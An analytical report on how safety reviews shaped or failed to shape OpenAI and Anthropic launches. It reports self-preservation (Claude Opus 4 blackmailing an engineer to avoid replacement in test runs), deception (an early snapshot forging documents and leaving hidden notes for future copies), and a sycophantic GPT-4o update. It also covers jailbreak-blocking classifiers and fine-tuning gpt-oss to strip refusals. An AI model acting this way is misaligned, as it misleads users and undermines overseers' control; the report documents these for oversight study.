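The claim that safety testing postponed GPT-4's launch is therefore graded "asserted only". OpenAI says it waited, but gives no date for GPT-4-early, no original schedule and no account of anyone deciding to hold the model back. An internal launch plan from the autumn of 2022 could raise the grade if it gave a launch date before 14 March 2023 and showed which unfinished work caused OpenAI to miss it.

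## OpenAI launches that skipped, rushed or overruled the review

In late 2022, while OpenAI was still testing GPT-4, Microsoft tested a version on Bing users in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), the joint body that was meant to clear such releases. This is the earliest of several episodes in which people inside or close to OpenAI say that someone avoided a safety review, rushed it or disregarded its result. The evidence varies widely. Microsoft has admitted the test in India, and OpenAI has admitted releasing a ChatGPT update despite its testers' doubts. But Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, contradicted the best-known accusation from the 2026 trial, that the company released GPT-4 Turbo without a review.

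### Three disputes about the DSB

*Musk v. Altman* went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, and some reports of the testimony treated three separate disputes about the DSB as one. OpenAI also had two boards, which adds to the confusion. The DSB reviewed releases, while the board of directors supervised the whole company and briefly fired Sam Altman in November 2023. The directors relied on Altman and other executives to tell them what the DSB had decided.

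| Dispute | When | The accusation | Did anything reach users unreviewed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India | Late 2022 | Microsoft tested the model on Bing users without the DSB's approval | Yes, as Microsoft eventually admitted |
| Three GPT-4 features | Around the same winter | Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved all three | Not established |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 | Altman told Murati that the legal department had waived the review | No, according to Murati |

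### Microsoft's test in India

The India test became widely known in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 and had since resigned, described it to The New York Times. He said people had told him that Microsoft ran the test without the DSB's approval. He said the DSB learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely.

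Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After investigating further, it told the newspaper that Bing had run a small test that included results from an early version of GPT-4. The DSB had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later. Senator Warren and Congresswoman Trahan cited the episode in a letter to Altman as evidence that OpenAI's leadership had put profits before safety.

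The review was bypassed. Microsoft admitted this after first denying it, and had nothing to gain by admitting it. The later approval doesn't change this, since people had already used the model. Neither company appears to have published how many people took part, how long the test ran or when the approval came.

It is less clear who at OpenAI knew. Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman, that OpenAI's directors heard about the test by accident, when an employee stopped one of them on the way out of a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman, the company's president, had mentioned it during the meeting. If Hagey is right, the directors could not have intervened. But her account doesn't show that Altman agreed to the test in advance, and Microsoft, not OpenAI, ran it.

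Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified that the model used in India posed little risk. Her opinion carries some weight because Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, and a more alarming account would have suited them better. It also fits what OpenAI's red teamers later found, which was that GPT-4 was of limited help with the most dangerous tasks. They were still working when Microsoft ran its test, so Microsoft could not have relied on their results. It had skipped the step meant to establish the model's risk, and was lucky that the model turned out to be fairly harmless.

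### The three GPT-4 features

Hagey also writes that, around the same winter, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who specialised in AI policy, asked for proof and found documentation for only one.

This would mean that Altman gave the directors false information about a safety review, but not necessarily that OpenAI released two features without a review. The company may still have been preparing them. Altman may have confused an ongoing review with a finished one, or the DSB may have approved the features before anyone recorded the approval. The DSB's records and the features' release dates would settle this, but neither seems to be public.

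On a podcast in May 2024, Toner made the same complaint in general terms under her own name, saying that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. Bret Taylor, who became board chair after Altman's return, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed Altman's firing and found that it was not due to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

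Taylor's reply and Toner's complaint are compatible. Directors can lose confidence in a chief executive because he misinforms them, even about safety reviews, without believing that any particular product is dangerous. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court* quotes a report that Toner testified at the trial that the directors' main worry had been Altman's leadership and his relationships with investors, not whether ChatGPT was safe.

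It is partly documented that Altman misinformed the directors about the three features. A bypass is unproven.

### Murati and GPT-4 Turbo

In November 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could process much longer texts. The dispute over its review came up at the trial on 6 May 2026, when Musk's lawyers played a video of Murati's deposition.

Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that Altman told Murati OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, and found that his account didn't match Altman's. As a precaution, she had the DSB review the model anyway. When a lawyer later asked her whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

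Peters doesn't name the model. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies it as GPT-4 Turbo, based on The New Yorker's reporting from a month earlier. Hagey gave essentially the same account of GPT-4 Turbo in 2025.

On this account, Murati prevented a bypass of the review by checking Altman's claim with the head of the legal department. This is a rare case of someone at OpenAI enforcing a safety procedure against the chief executive's stated view. Murati was one of the most senior people in the company, though, and not on a safety team. A junior tester who had heard the same thing from Altman might not have felt able to check it with the head of the legal department.

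Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reported that the nonprofit expert David Schizer, asked to assume this was true, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Murati's testimony, which the jury had heard the day before, supports the claim that Altman made a false statement but contradicts the claim that there was no review.

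The claim that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo unreviewed and Murati's account could both be right only if OpenAI gave some customers the model before the DSB had finished reviewing it. Murati described no such early access in the testimony that Peters reports. Her account is much stronger because she was responsible for the model and had arranged the review herself, so the claim should not appear in a list of bypasses.

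Whether Altman lied is harder to judge. Murati described a "misalignment" between the two men's statements, a milder word than "lie", before giving her flat "No". The DSB only had to approve models above a certain level of ability, so Altman might have mistaken a lawyer's remark about that limit for a waiver. The exact wording would matter, but Peters doesn't quote what Kwon told Murati.

### How India got into the story

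In *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, Business Insider reports the testimony of Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who fired Altman. She said Altman had wrongly claimed that the legal department saw no need for the DSB to review GPT-4 Turbo "before its launch in India".

This account can't be right as written. The test in India took place about a year before GPT-4 Turbo came out, and Microsoft has said it involved an early version of GPT-4. Either McCauley conflated the two disputes in her deposition or the reporter did. The version on Slashdot mentions only GPT-4 Turbo. Readers of the longer version could conclude that OpenAI deliberately launched a finished product in India after Altman had invented a legal excuse, which is far worse than anything the evidence supports.

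### What the other witnesses add

Murati, Toner, McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who turned against Altman in 2023, all questioned Altman's honesty, but on GPT-4 Turbo Murati may be the only independent source. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) recounts that Murati reportedly gave Sutskever screenshots and other material about Altman, and that he put his concerns to the directors in a 52-page memo. McCauley was not part of Altman's conversation with Murati, so she presumably learned of it this way. Her testimony is useful mainly as a sign that the story was already circulating in 2023, before Musk sued.

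There are also reasons to be careful with Murati, who now runs Thinking Machines Lab, a competitor of OpenAI. Her conduct during the crisis was confusing too. She supplied much of the case against Altman, then put her name first on the employees' letter demanding his return. Toner complained that Murati had waited to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

Still, Murati's dissatisfaction predated the trial. Field describes a September 2022 document, apparently shared with Altman, in which she complained of constant panic, changing priorities and pressure to do everything fast. She told the court that her criticism of Altman was entirely about management. She also volunteered that GPT-4 Turbo had its review, which a witness who only wanted to hurt OpenAI would be unlikely to do.

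Toner's most relevant testimony was about the quality of the DSB's work. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, report that she compared making AI models to alchemy, with no clear-cut way to test for safety, and said the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. This faint praise suggests that a model could pass through the DSB, as GPT-4 Turbo did, without anyone learning much about its risks.

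Toner also said she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, a former director who has four children with Musk, testified that the whole board had voiced extreme concern about not hearing of it beforehand. This is a serious complaint about how OpenAI treated its directors, but it doesn't show that the company skipped a safety review of ChatGPT, because telling the directors was separate from getting the DSB's approval.

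Campbell testified that OpenAI had become more focused on products and had eliminated both of its long-term safety teams, including her own. About half her team, she said, had left rather than take another job there. She had signed the letter asking for Altman's return, but only because she feared that OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she trusted even less on safety. She also said that Musk's company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI.

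### Altman's reply and the verdict

Altman testified on 12 May that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings", according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He accepted that trust between him and the directors had broken down, and told Molo he did not think he had misled people he did business with. KTVU's account of that day includes no specific answer from him about GPT-4 Turbo, the three features or India.

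OpenAI's best witness on safety was Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee. He told the jury that about 200 people at the company worked on safety and that, in his experience, it had not put profit first. But Kolter joined the board in August 2024, after all three disputes and the launch of GPT-4o, so he had no first-hand knowledge of them as a director.

Musk had sued for breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers early on that "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought his case too late, without deciding who was right about any of the above. Their verdict was advisory, according to Michigan Public (2026), but the judge agreed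 with it and dismissed the case.

OpenAI won outright because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Musk Loses Blockbuster OpenAI Suit as Jury Says Too Late* (2026) reported that the verdict left his core arguments largely unaddressed. Musk said he would appeal. The judge suggested that this would be difficult because when the time limit ran out was a factual question, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Even a successful appeal on that question would not by itself establish what Altman said to Murati.

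### GPT-4o and the week of tests

By the spring of 2024, OpenAI had a Preparedness Framework, with tests for abilities that could lead to catastrophic harm. The company released GPT-4o, a faster model that could also handle sound and images, on 13 May, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference.

In July, Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski of The Washington Post reported that members of the safety team had felt pressured to speed through the new tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. They cited three unnamed people familiar with the matter. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and one of the three complained that the company had planned it without knowing whether the model was safe to launch.

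An OpenAI spokeswoman said that the company had not cut corners, though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, told the newspaper that the tests had taken one week. The representative said that this was enough time to complete them, but that the schedule had been squeezed and the company was rethinking its approach.

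That September, Deepa Seetharaman reported in The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had asked researchers for more thorough safety tests than it had first planned and had given them nine days. Executives wanted to present GPT-4o before Google's conference. Staff worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results, which indicated that the model was safe enough to release. According to people familiar with the project, a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs or get them to do dangerous things.

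OpenAI's August system card rated GPT-4o's persuasiveness as just over the line from low to medium risk, and the framework then in force allowed the release of models rated medium. If the later analysis led to this rating, two more weeks of testing might not have moved the launch date. They could still have given staff time to reduce the problem before the public had the model, which some employees wished had happened.

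OpenAI has also described a much longer period of testing. It wrote in its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme in which AI companies report on their own practices, that more than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before deployment. This is consistent with the newspapers' accounts, since outsiders can spend months exploring unfinished versions while employees have only a week for the formal tests of dangerous abilities.

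According to OpenAI's system card, however, the outside red teaming ran from early March to late June 2024. The public began using GPT-4o's text and image features in mid-May, so a good part of this work came after the launch. The later testing could still affect the voice features, which OpenAI had held back, but it couldn't have informed the decision to release the rest of the model.

OpenAI compressed the review of GPT-4o but did not bypass or override it. Its staff ran the tests, and none of the reports describes a reviewer who formally recommended against the launch. A company representative confirmed that the review was compressed into a single week. The cause is only partly documented. Both newspapers attribute the compression to the launch date, but their sources are unnamed and could be the same people.

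Families have since taken the accusation to court. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026) covers a suit by a Canadian mother who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her 24-year-old daughter's suicidal thoughts and failed to intervene over 18 months. Her claims are unproven and may well rely on the same press reports. They also concern a harm that the hurried tests for catastrophic risks were not designed to find. Other safety tests might have caught the problem, but the reports of rushed testing are mainly about the tests for catastrophic risks.

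### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave staff and outside groups just days to evaluate new models, according to eight people familiar with its testing. Some testers had less than a week for o3, a model designed to reason at length before answering, whereas GPT-4's testers had about six months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work.

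The comparison between six months and a few days exaggerates how much safety testing OpenAI had cut. The length of a test is only a rough measure of its quality. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. This is plausible, since a program can run thousands of chemistry questions through a model overnight, and staff who have tested several models don't have to design every test from scratch. OpenAI also spent part of GPT-4's six months making the model usable.

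Automation helps less with problems nobody has thought to look for. The tester who needed two months to find a dangerous ability in GPT-4 was presumably not running a fixed list of questions. Finding such problems takes a person who tries things, notices something odd and follows it up, and a shorter deadline leaves less time for this.

Criddle raised two further objections, unrelated to timing. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune models for dangerous tasks to see what a determined person could get out of them, but Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, pointed out that it had done so only to a limited extent and with an older model. OpenAI answered that there was no agreed way to run such tests and that it was confident in its methods. Criddle also objected that the company often tested earlier versions of a model rather than the one it released. OpenAI called the versions basically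 identical. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, five days after the article. METR tested the model before launch and wrote that it had done so in a relatively short time, and that further effort would probably reveal greater abilities. The statement matters because METR made it under its own name and had no obvious reason to annoy a company whose cooperation it needed.

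OpenAI confirmed that it had shortened its tests and disputed only the importance of the change. The claim that testing became less thorough is only partly documented. It rests on unnamed testers and a remark by METR, and no one has published a comparison showing which risks OpenAI examined for GPT-4 but neglected for o3. Criddle's sources described a general practice of rushing tests, not a particular launch that went ahead against a reviewer's advice.

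Testers may have gained some time since then. The two delays that Kolter's committee formally requested could have restored some of the testing time that Criddle's sources had lost, but Kolter's testimony is too vague to show whether they did. OpenAI also announced in November 2026 that it would start reviews earlier, which should help if it does.

### The update that flattered users

OpenAI's clearest override of the review involved a routine update to GPT-4o. The model had been the standard one in ChatGPT for almost a year, and OpenAI had changed its personality several times. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out a new version that flattered users excessively. A week later, OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

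According to that post, OpenAI rewards a model on several signals at once during post-training, and for this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often press thumbs-up on answers that agree with them. The new signal weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI thought the model's memory of earlier conversations might have made the problem worse in some cases.

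Before launch, the update went through OpenAI's usual checks. It did well on automated tests, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. But some expert testers who chatted with the model said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so the testers had only their impressions to set against the favourable results. OpenAI considered withholding the update because of these impressions but launched it, and later called this "the wrong call".

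OpenAI also wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times reported a conflicting account in November 2025. A member of the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found the new version too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy. However, users in the trial had preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily, and OpenAI gave those results more weight than the team's concerns.

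If OpenAI's account is right, the testers had a vague unease that any company might have discounted. The employees' account would mean that testers had identified the exact problem before launch, and that the people in charge chose to rely on a measure of how much users enjoyed the product. The employees' version is more detailed, but OpenAI's was written within days. A channel about sycophancy could also have dealt with a longer-running worry about GPT-4o rather than this update.

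OpenAI overrode its testers. The override is well documented because the company has said that it knew of their doubts, considered holding the update back and released it anyway. The case was milder than Google's launch of Bard, where reviewers had reportedly recommended blocking the release in a formal risk evaluation. At OpenAI, the doubts came from people checking how the model behaved in conversation, and the company doesn't describe any of them as asking it to stop the launch. It also didn't say who made the decision.

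OpenAI withdrew the update quickly after users spent the weekend posting examples of the chatbot praising terrible ideas and Altman agreed publicly that it had become annoying. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Public complaints about the model's behaviour prompted the reversal, although OpenAI's testers had raised their own concerns before the update reached any users, when acting on them would have been much easier.

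OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the user trials looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try updates early.

On paper, this covers harms short of a catastrophe, which the Preparedness Framework does not. It also removes the objection that the testers had no numbers, which prevailed in April. But OpenAI didn't say which employees could block a launch on these grounds, or whether an executive who liked the results of a user trial could still overrule them.

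## Safeguards and limits added before launch, 2024 to early 2026

When a safety concern changes a launch, the company usually still releases the product, but later, without a feature or with added protections. OpenAI and Anthropic did this with three of the four products below. OpenAI planned to do the same with the fourth, an erotic mode for ChatGPT, but shelved the project.

| Product | Planned release | Actual release | Concern | Change | Announced by |
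|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode | Late June 2024, to a small group | 30 July 2024 to the small group; from 24 September to other subscribers | Detecting and refusing "certain content" | About a month's delay | OpenAI, on X |
| Claude Opus 4 | No public date | 22 May 2025 | Possible help with making weapons | Stricter safeguards | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's open-weight models | June, then mid-July 2025 | 5 August 2025 | "High-risk areas" (July only) | About three weeks of further tests | Sam Altman, on X |
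| ChatGPT's adult mode | December 2025, then early 2026 | None by September 2026 | Emotional dependence, access by minors | Cut to text only, then shelved | OpenAI confirmed the hold |

### A month for ChatGPT's voice

When OpenAI released GPT-4o's text and image features in May 2024, it also demonstrated a voice mode that replied fast enough for natural conversation. It planned to give a small group of ChatGPT Plus subscribers access in late June, but on 25 June it announced that it needed another month. One example of the remaining work, according to the statement quoted by VentureBeat, was improving the model's ability to "detect and refuse certain content". The Decoder reported that OpenAI was also working on the user experience and infrastructure. OpenAI planned to give all Plus subscribers access in the autumn, but the timetable depended on meeting a "high safety and reliability bar",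 according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT fans are furious as OpenAI delays rollout of next-gen Voice Mode*.

OpenAI never explained what "certain content" meant. Its August system card for GPT-4o reported that in rare cases during testing, the model had imitated the user's voice. The company limited the model to a few preset voices and added a program to detect when it used any other voice. OpenAI didn't link this problem to the delay, but the original schedule was tight. A launch in late June would have left almost no time to act on the last results from outside red teamers.

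The delay is hard to attribute because the infrastructure also had to be ready. A voice assistant has to answer almost instantly, and if OpenAI's servers could not do this until late July, the safety work did not add to the delay. OpenAI did not reveal whether the safety or infrastructure work finished last, or whether anyone on a safety team had asked for the month's delay. The claim that safety work delayed voice mode is partly documented.

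### Claude Opus 4 and the weapons tests

Anthropic didn't announce a release date for Claude Opus 4 in advance, so outsiders can't tell whether safety work delayed it. The evidence that safety work changed how the company released it is much stronger.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The company had released all its earlier models under the second level, ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

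Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Scores averaged 25% without Claude, 42% with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% with Opus 4, or 2.53 times the score without Claude.

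Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was within the acceptable range, but the groups were small and the averages had margins of error of 11 to 13 percentage points. If the group without Claude had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been almost 2.9. Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out the need for ASL-3.

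The other tests gave mixed results. On one of two long virology tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign that a model needed ASL-3. But it outperformed experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below the level of concern of 27. Everyone in the planning trial also made critical mistakes.

Unusually, the system card also identifies who was involved in the decision. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team reported the results, and the separate, internal Alignment Stress Testing team criticised the report. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive read both documents and chose ASL-3 for Opus 4 and ASL-2 for Sonnet 4.

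Anthropic had largely prepared for this outcome. According to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it decided after launching its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to give its next top model the stronger protections even if it had not established that they were needed. The red team therefore didn't have to persuade anyone to stop a launch while engineers built safeguards from scratch, which is probably why the release changed a lot without a visible delay.

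Anthropic calls the decision precautionary, which makes it sound more optional than it was. According to its announcement, the policy also requires the higher level if the company has not yet determined that a model is "sufficiently far below" the threshold. After those test results, Anthropic would have found it hard to justify ASL-2 under its own rules.

### What ASL-3 added

The main new safeguard was Constitutional Classifiers, a set of separate language models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic wrote a description of prohibited, borderline and clearly permitted uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably defeat a model's safeguards. They aren't meant to hide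 single facts anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin.

Anthropic also added slower monitoring of past conversations, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and exemptions for vetted organisations with a legitimate need for blocked material. To protect the model's weights from theft, it introduced more than 100 security controls. One requires two people to authorise access to the weights, and another limits how fast data can leave the computers that store them. The weights are so large that a thief would have to copy them slowly or create a noticeable burst of traffic.

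When Anthropic reran its biology-related test prompts with the new safeguards switched on, the safeguards blocked every harmful answer. These were Anthropic's own prompts, however, and people looking for jailbreaks had already found a few that might work, which the company said it knew how to fix. Still, the case is well documented because, when it launched the model, Anthropic described a specific concern, the tests behind it and the resulting change.

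### Apollo's advice on an early version

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, to examine an early snapshot of Opus 4. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. In some tests, the snapshot forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading computer worms. Apollo didn't think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe through such behaviour, but advised against deploying it "either internally or externally".

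Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) and Fortune (2025) both reported this advice within two days of the launch. Their source was Anthropic's own system card. Fortune noted that Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for publishing such documents late or not at all.

Anthropic's staff had seen similar behaviour and attributed most of it to the snapshot's tendency to follow harmful system prompts, a developer's standing instructions to a model. For instance, early versions searched for weapons-grade nuclear material when a system prompt told them to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web. Staff found that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. They did not think this was the only cause, and correcting the problem took several kinds of changes to the training. According to Anthropic,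 the released model very rarely behaved this way.

When Anthropic published the card, it had no results from Apollo for the final version. It relied on its own tests of similar situations, which suggested that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. The model still resorted to blackmail in one invented scenario, where it learned that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair, and its only options were to accept being replaced or blackmail the engineer. It chose blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails it read described the replacement as a more capable model with the same values.

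Apollo is an outside tester, so its advice doesn't show that Anthropic's own safety staff opposed the launch or could have stopped it. Anthropic also didn't override Apollo by releasing Opus 4, because Apollo had no say in the decision and its advice concerned a version that Anthropic then changed. Internal staff did have enough time and access to diagnose a serious fault and largely repair it before launch. It is well documented that a safety concern led to this repair, but Apollo's part is less certain, because the staff already knew about most of the behaviour and might have made the same changes without Apollo's report. New results from Apollo on the final model would have been the best check on whether those changes were sufficient.

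### The open-weight models and their two postponements

Anthropic can tighten its classifiers or withdraw Opus 4 at any time because the model runs on computers it controls. OpenAI gave up this option with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which it released in August 2025 as its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that once the weights are released, determined attackers can retrain a model to ignore its refusals, and the company can neither add safeguards nor revoke access. Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote "This one can't be deprecated" in a post quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

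Altman postponed the release twice. In June 2025 he wrote that the research team had done something unexpected that would be worth the wait, so the first postponement was to improve the product. On 12 July, a few days before the new launch date, he announced a second postponement. According to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*, he wrote that OpenAI needed "time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", and didn't know how long this would take. OpenAI released the models on 5 August, about three weeks after the planned July launch, so safety accounted for at most those three weeks of the delay.

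### Making the model as dangerous as possible

Because people can retrain open-weight models, OpenAI tested what an attacker could turn the larger gpt-oss model into. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

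OpenAI's researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then made two specialised versions. They trained the biology version to search the web and gave it expert material, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors inserted by o3, another OpenAI model. They trained the hacking version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player exploits a weakness in a program to recover hidden text.

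The researchers compared both versions with o3, which OpenAI had already judged below High under its Preparedness Framework. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the others. It was still worse than human experts at correcting faulty protocols. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran four more tests, on which the biology version performed about as well as o3 on average.

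The training hardly improved the model's hacking, partly because the original had never refused the hacking tests. Many of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or abandoning promising approaches too soon. Neither the version trained for hacking nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either area. The company also asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to check its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. Its changes included adding a test built from unpublished protocols. It declined to drop a test described as unrealistic in one recommendation, saying the test still gave a useful warning.

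### How rivals' models changed the answer

Neither the model card nor the paper mentions the July postponement, so the fine-tuning experiments may have been under way, or even mostly finished, before Altman announced it. But OpenAI must have compared gpt-oss with Qwen 3 Thinking during the extra weeks, because the Chinese company Alibaba released that open-weight model in late July.

SecureBio had found that the biology version of gpt-oss generally outperformed DeepSeek's R1-0528, then the most capable open-weight model available for comparison. This suggested that releasing gpt-oss would make open models somewhat more useful to someone planning a biological attack. By August, however, two new Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, were competitive with the biology version in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI drew on this comparison in concluding that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly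 advance what open models could do in this area.

The release thus looked safer after the extra weeks partly because other companies had published comparable models in the meantime. This reasoning is partly sound, because a model adds little danger if attackers can already download one that is just as useful. But Wallace and colleagues point out that a series of releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could eventually bring open models to High without any single release seeming to matter. They recommend considering a model's total risk as well as the risk it adds beyond existing models. Their comparison made gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous because they did not retrain the rival models. However, their own training dataset was fairly small, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model.

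The claim that safety testing delayed gpt-oss is partly documented. Altman gave a safety reason days before a planned launch, and OpenAI later published detailed test results. But he didn't name a specific danger or say who had raised it, and the published results didn't require a change to the model. Wallace and colleagues report that the tests contributed to the decision to release it.

### The adult mode and its critics

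In October 2025 Altman promised that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults that December. Futurism, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that many employees and executives learned of the plan from his announcement. OpenAI missed the December date and moved its target to the first quarter of 2026.

Ryan Beiermeister, then OpenAI's vice president of product policy, is the only employee whose objections are on record under her own name. Gadget Review's *OpenAI's X-Rated Chatbot Plan Triggers Internal Revolt* reports that she had warned colleagues about the feature's possible harms and about inadequate safeguards against child exploitation. OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026 over allegations that she denied, and said her departure was unrelated to her objections. Gadget Review suggests that OpenAI dismissed her because she was a critic, but its only evidence is the timing.

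That same month OpenAI told its council of outside experts on well-being about its plans. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the members unanimously objected. They argued that AI erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would get around the restrictions. One member, thinking of people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI could end up with a "sexy suicide coach".

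The software OpenAI used to estimate users' ages at one point mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* notes that around 100 million teenagers used ChatGPT each week, so this error rate could have given millions of them access to adult mode. OpenAI replied that its software met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. A stricter check would have locked out more adults, so the error rate was a problem for the product as well as for safety.

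OpenAI limited ChatGPT's planned adult mode to text and continued developing it. In early March it postponed the launch again. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's public reason was to focus on other products. NDTV's *'Adult Mode' On ChatGPT Delayed Amid Concerns Over Suicide Cases* attributes the delay to internal debate and technical problems. Both explanations may be true, since a company that needs engineers elsewhere has more reason to postpone a feature with an unreliable age check.

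On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the adult mode indefinitely. In the same week, OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, and a planned $1 billion investment from Disney collapsed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the hold and again cited its focus on other products, which it had also given as the reason for closing Sora, according to TechSpot. The company also said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). In September there was still no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

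The council's unanimous objection in January clearly wasn't enough by itself to stop the adult mode, because OpenAI was still preparing it in March. By the end of that month, the objections had become public, investors had joined the critics, and the company was cutting other projects. Any of these could have been the deciding factor. The many articles about the dispute add little independent support, because the council's reaction and the 12% figure both come from the same Wall Street Journal report. The role of safety concerns in stopping the feature is only partly documented, and the advisers' objections are better established than their influence. The council was also made up of outsiders, so its objections are weak evidence of the power of OpenAI's own safety teams.

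### Delay compared with alteration

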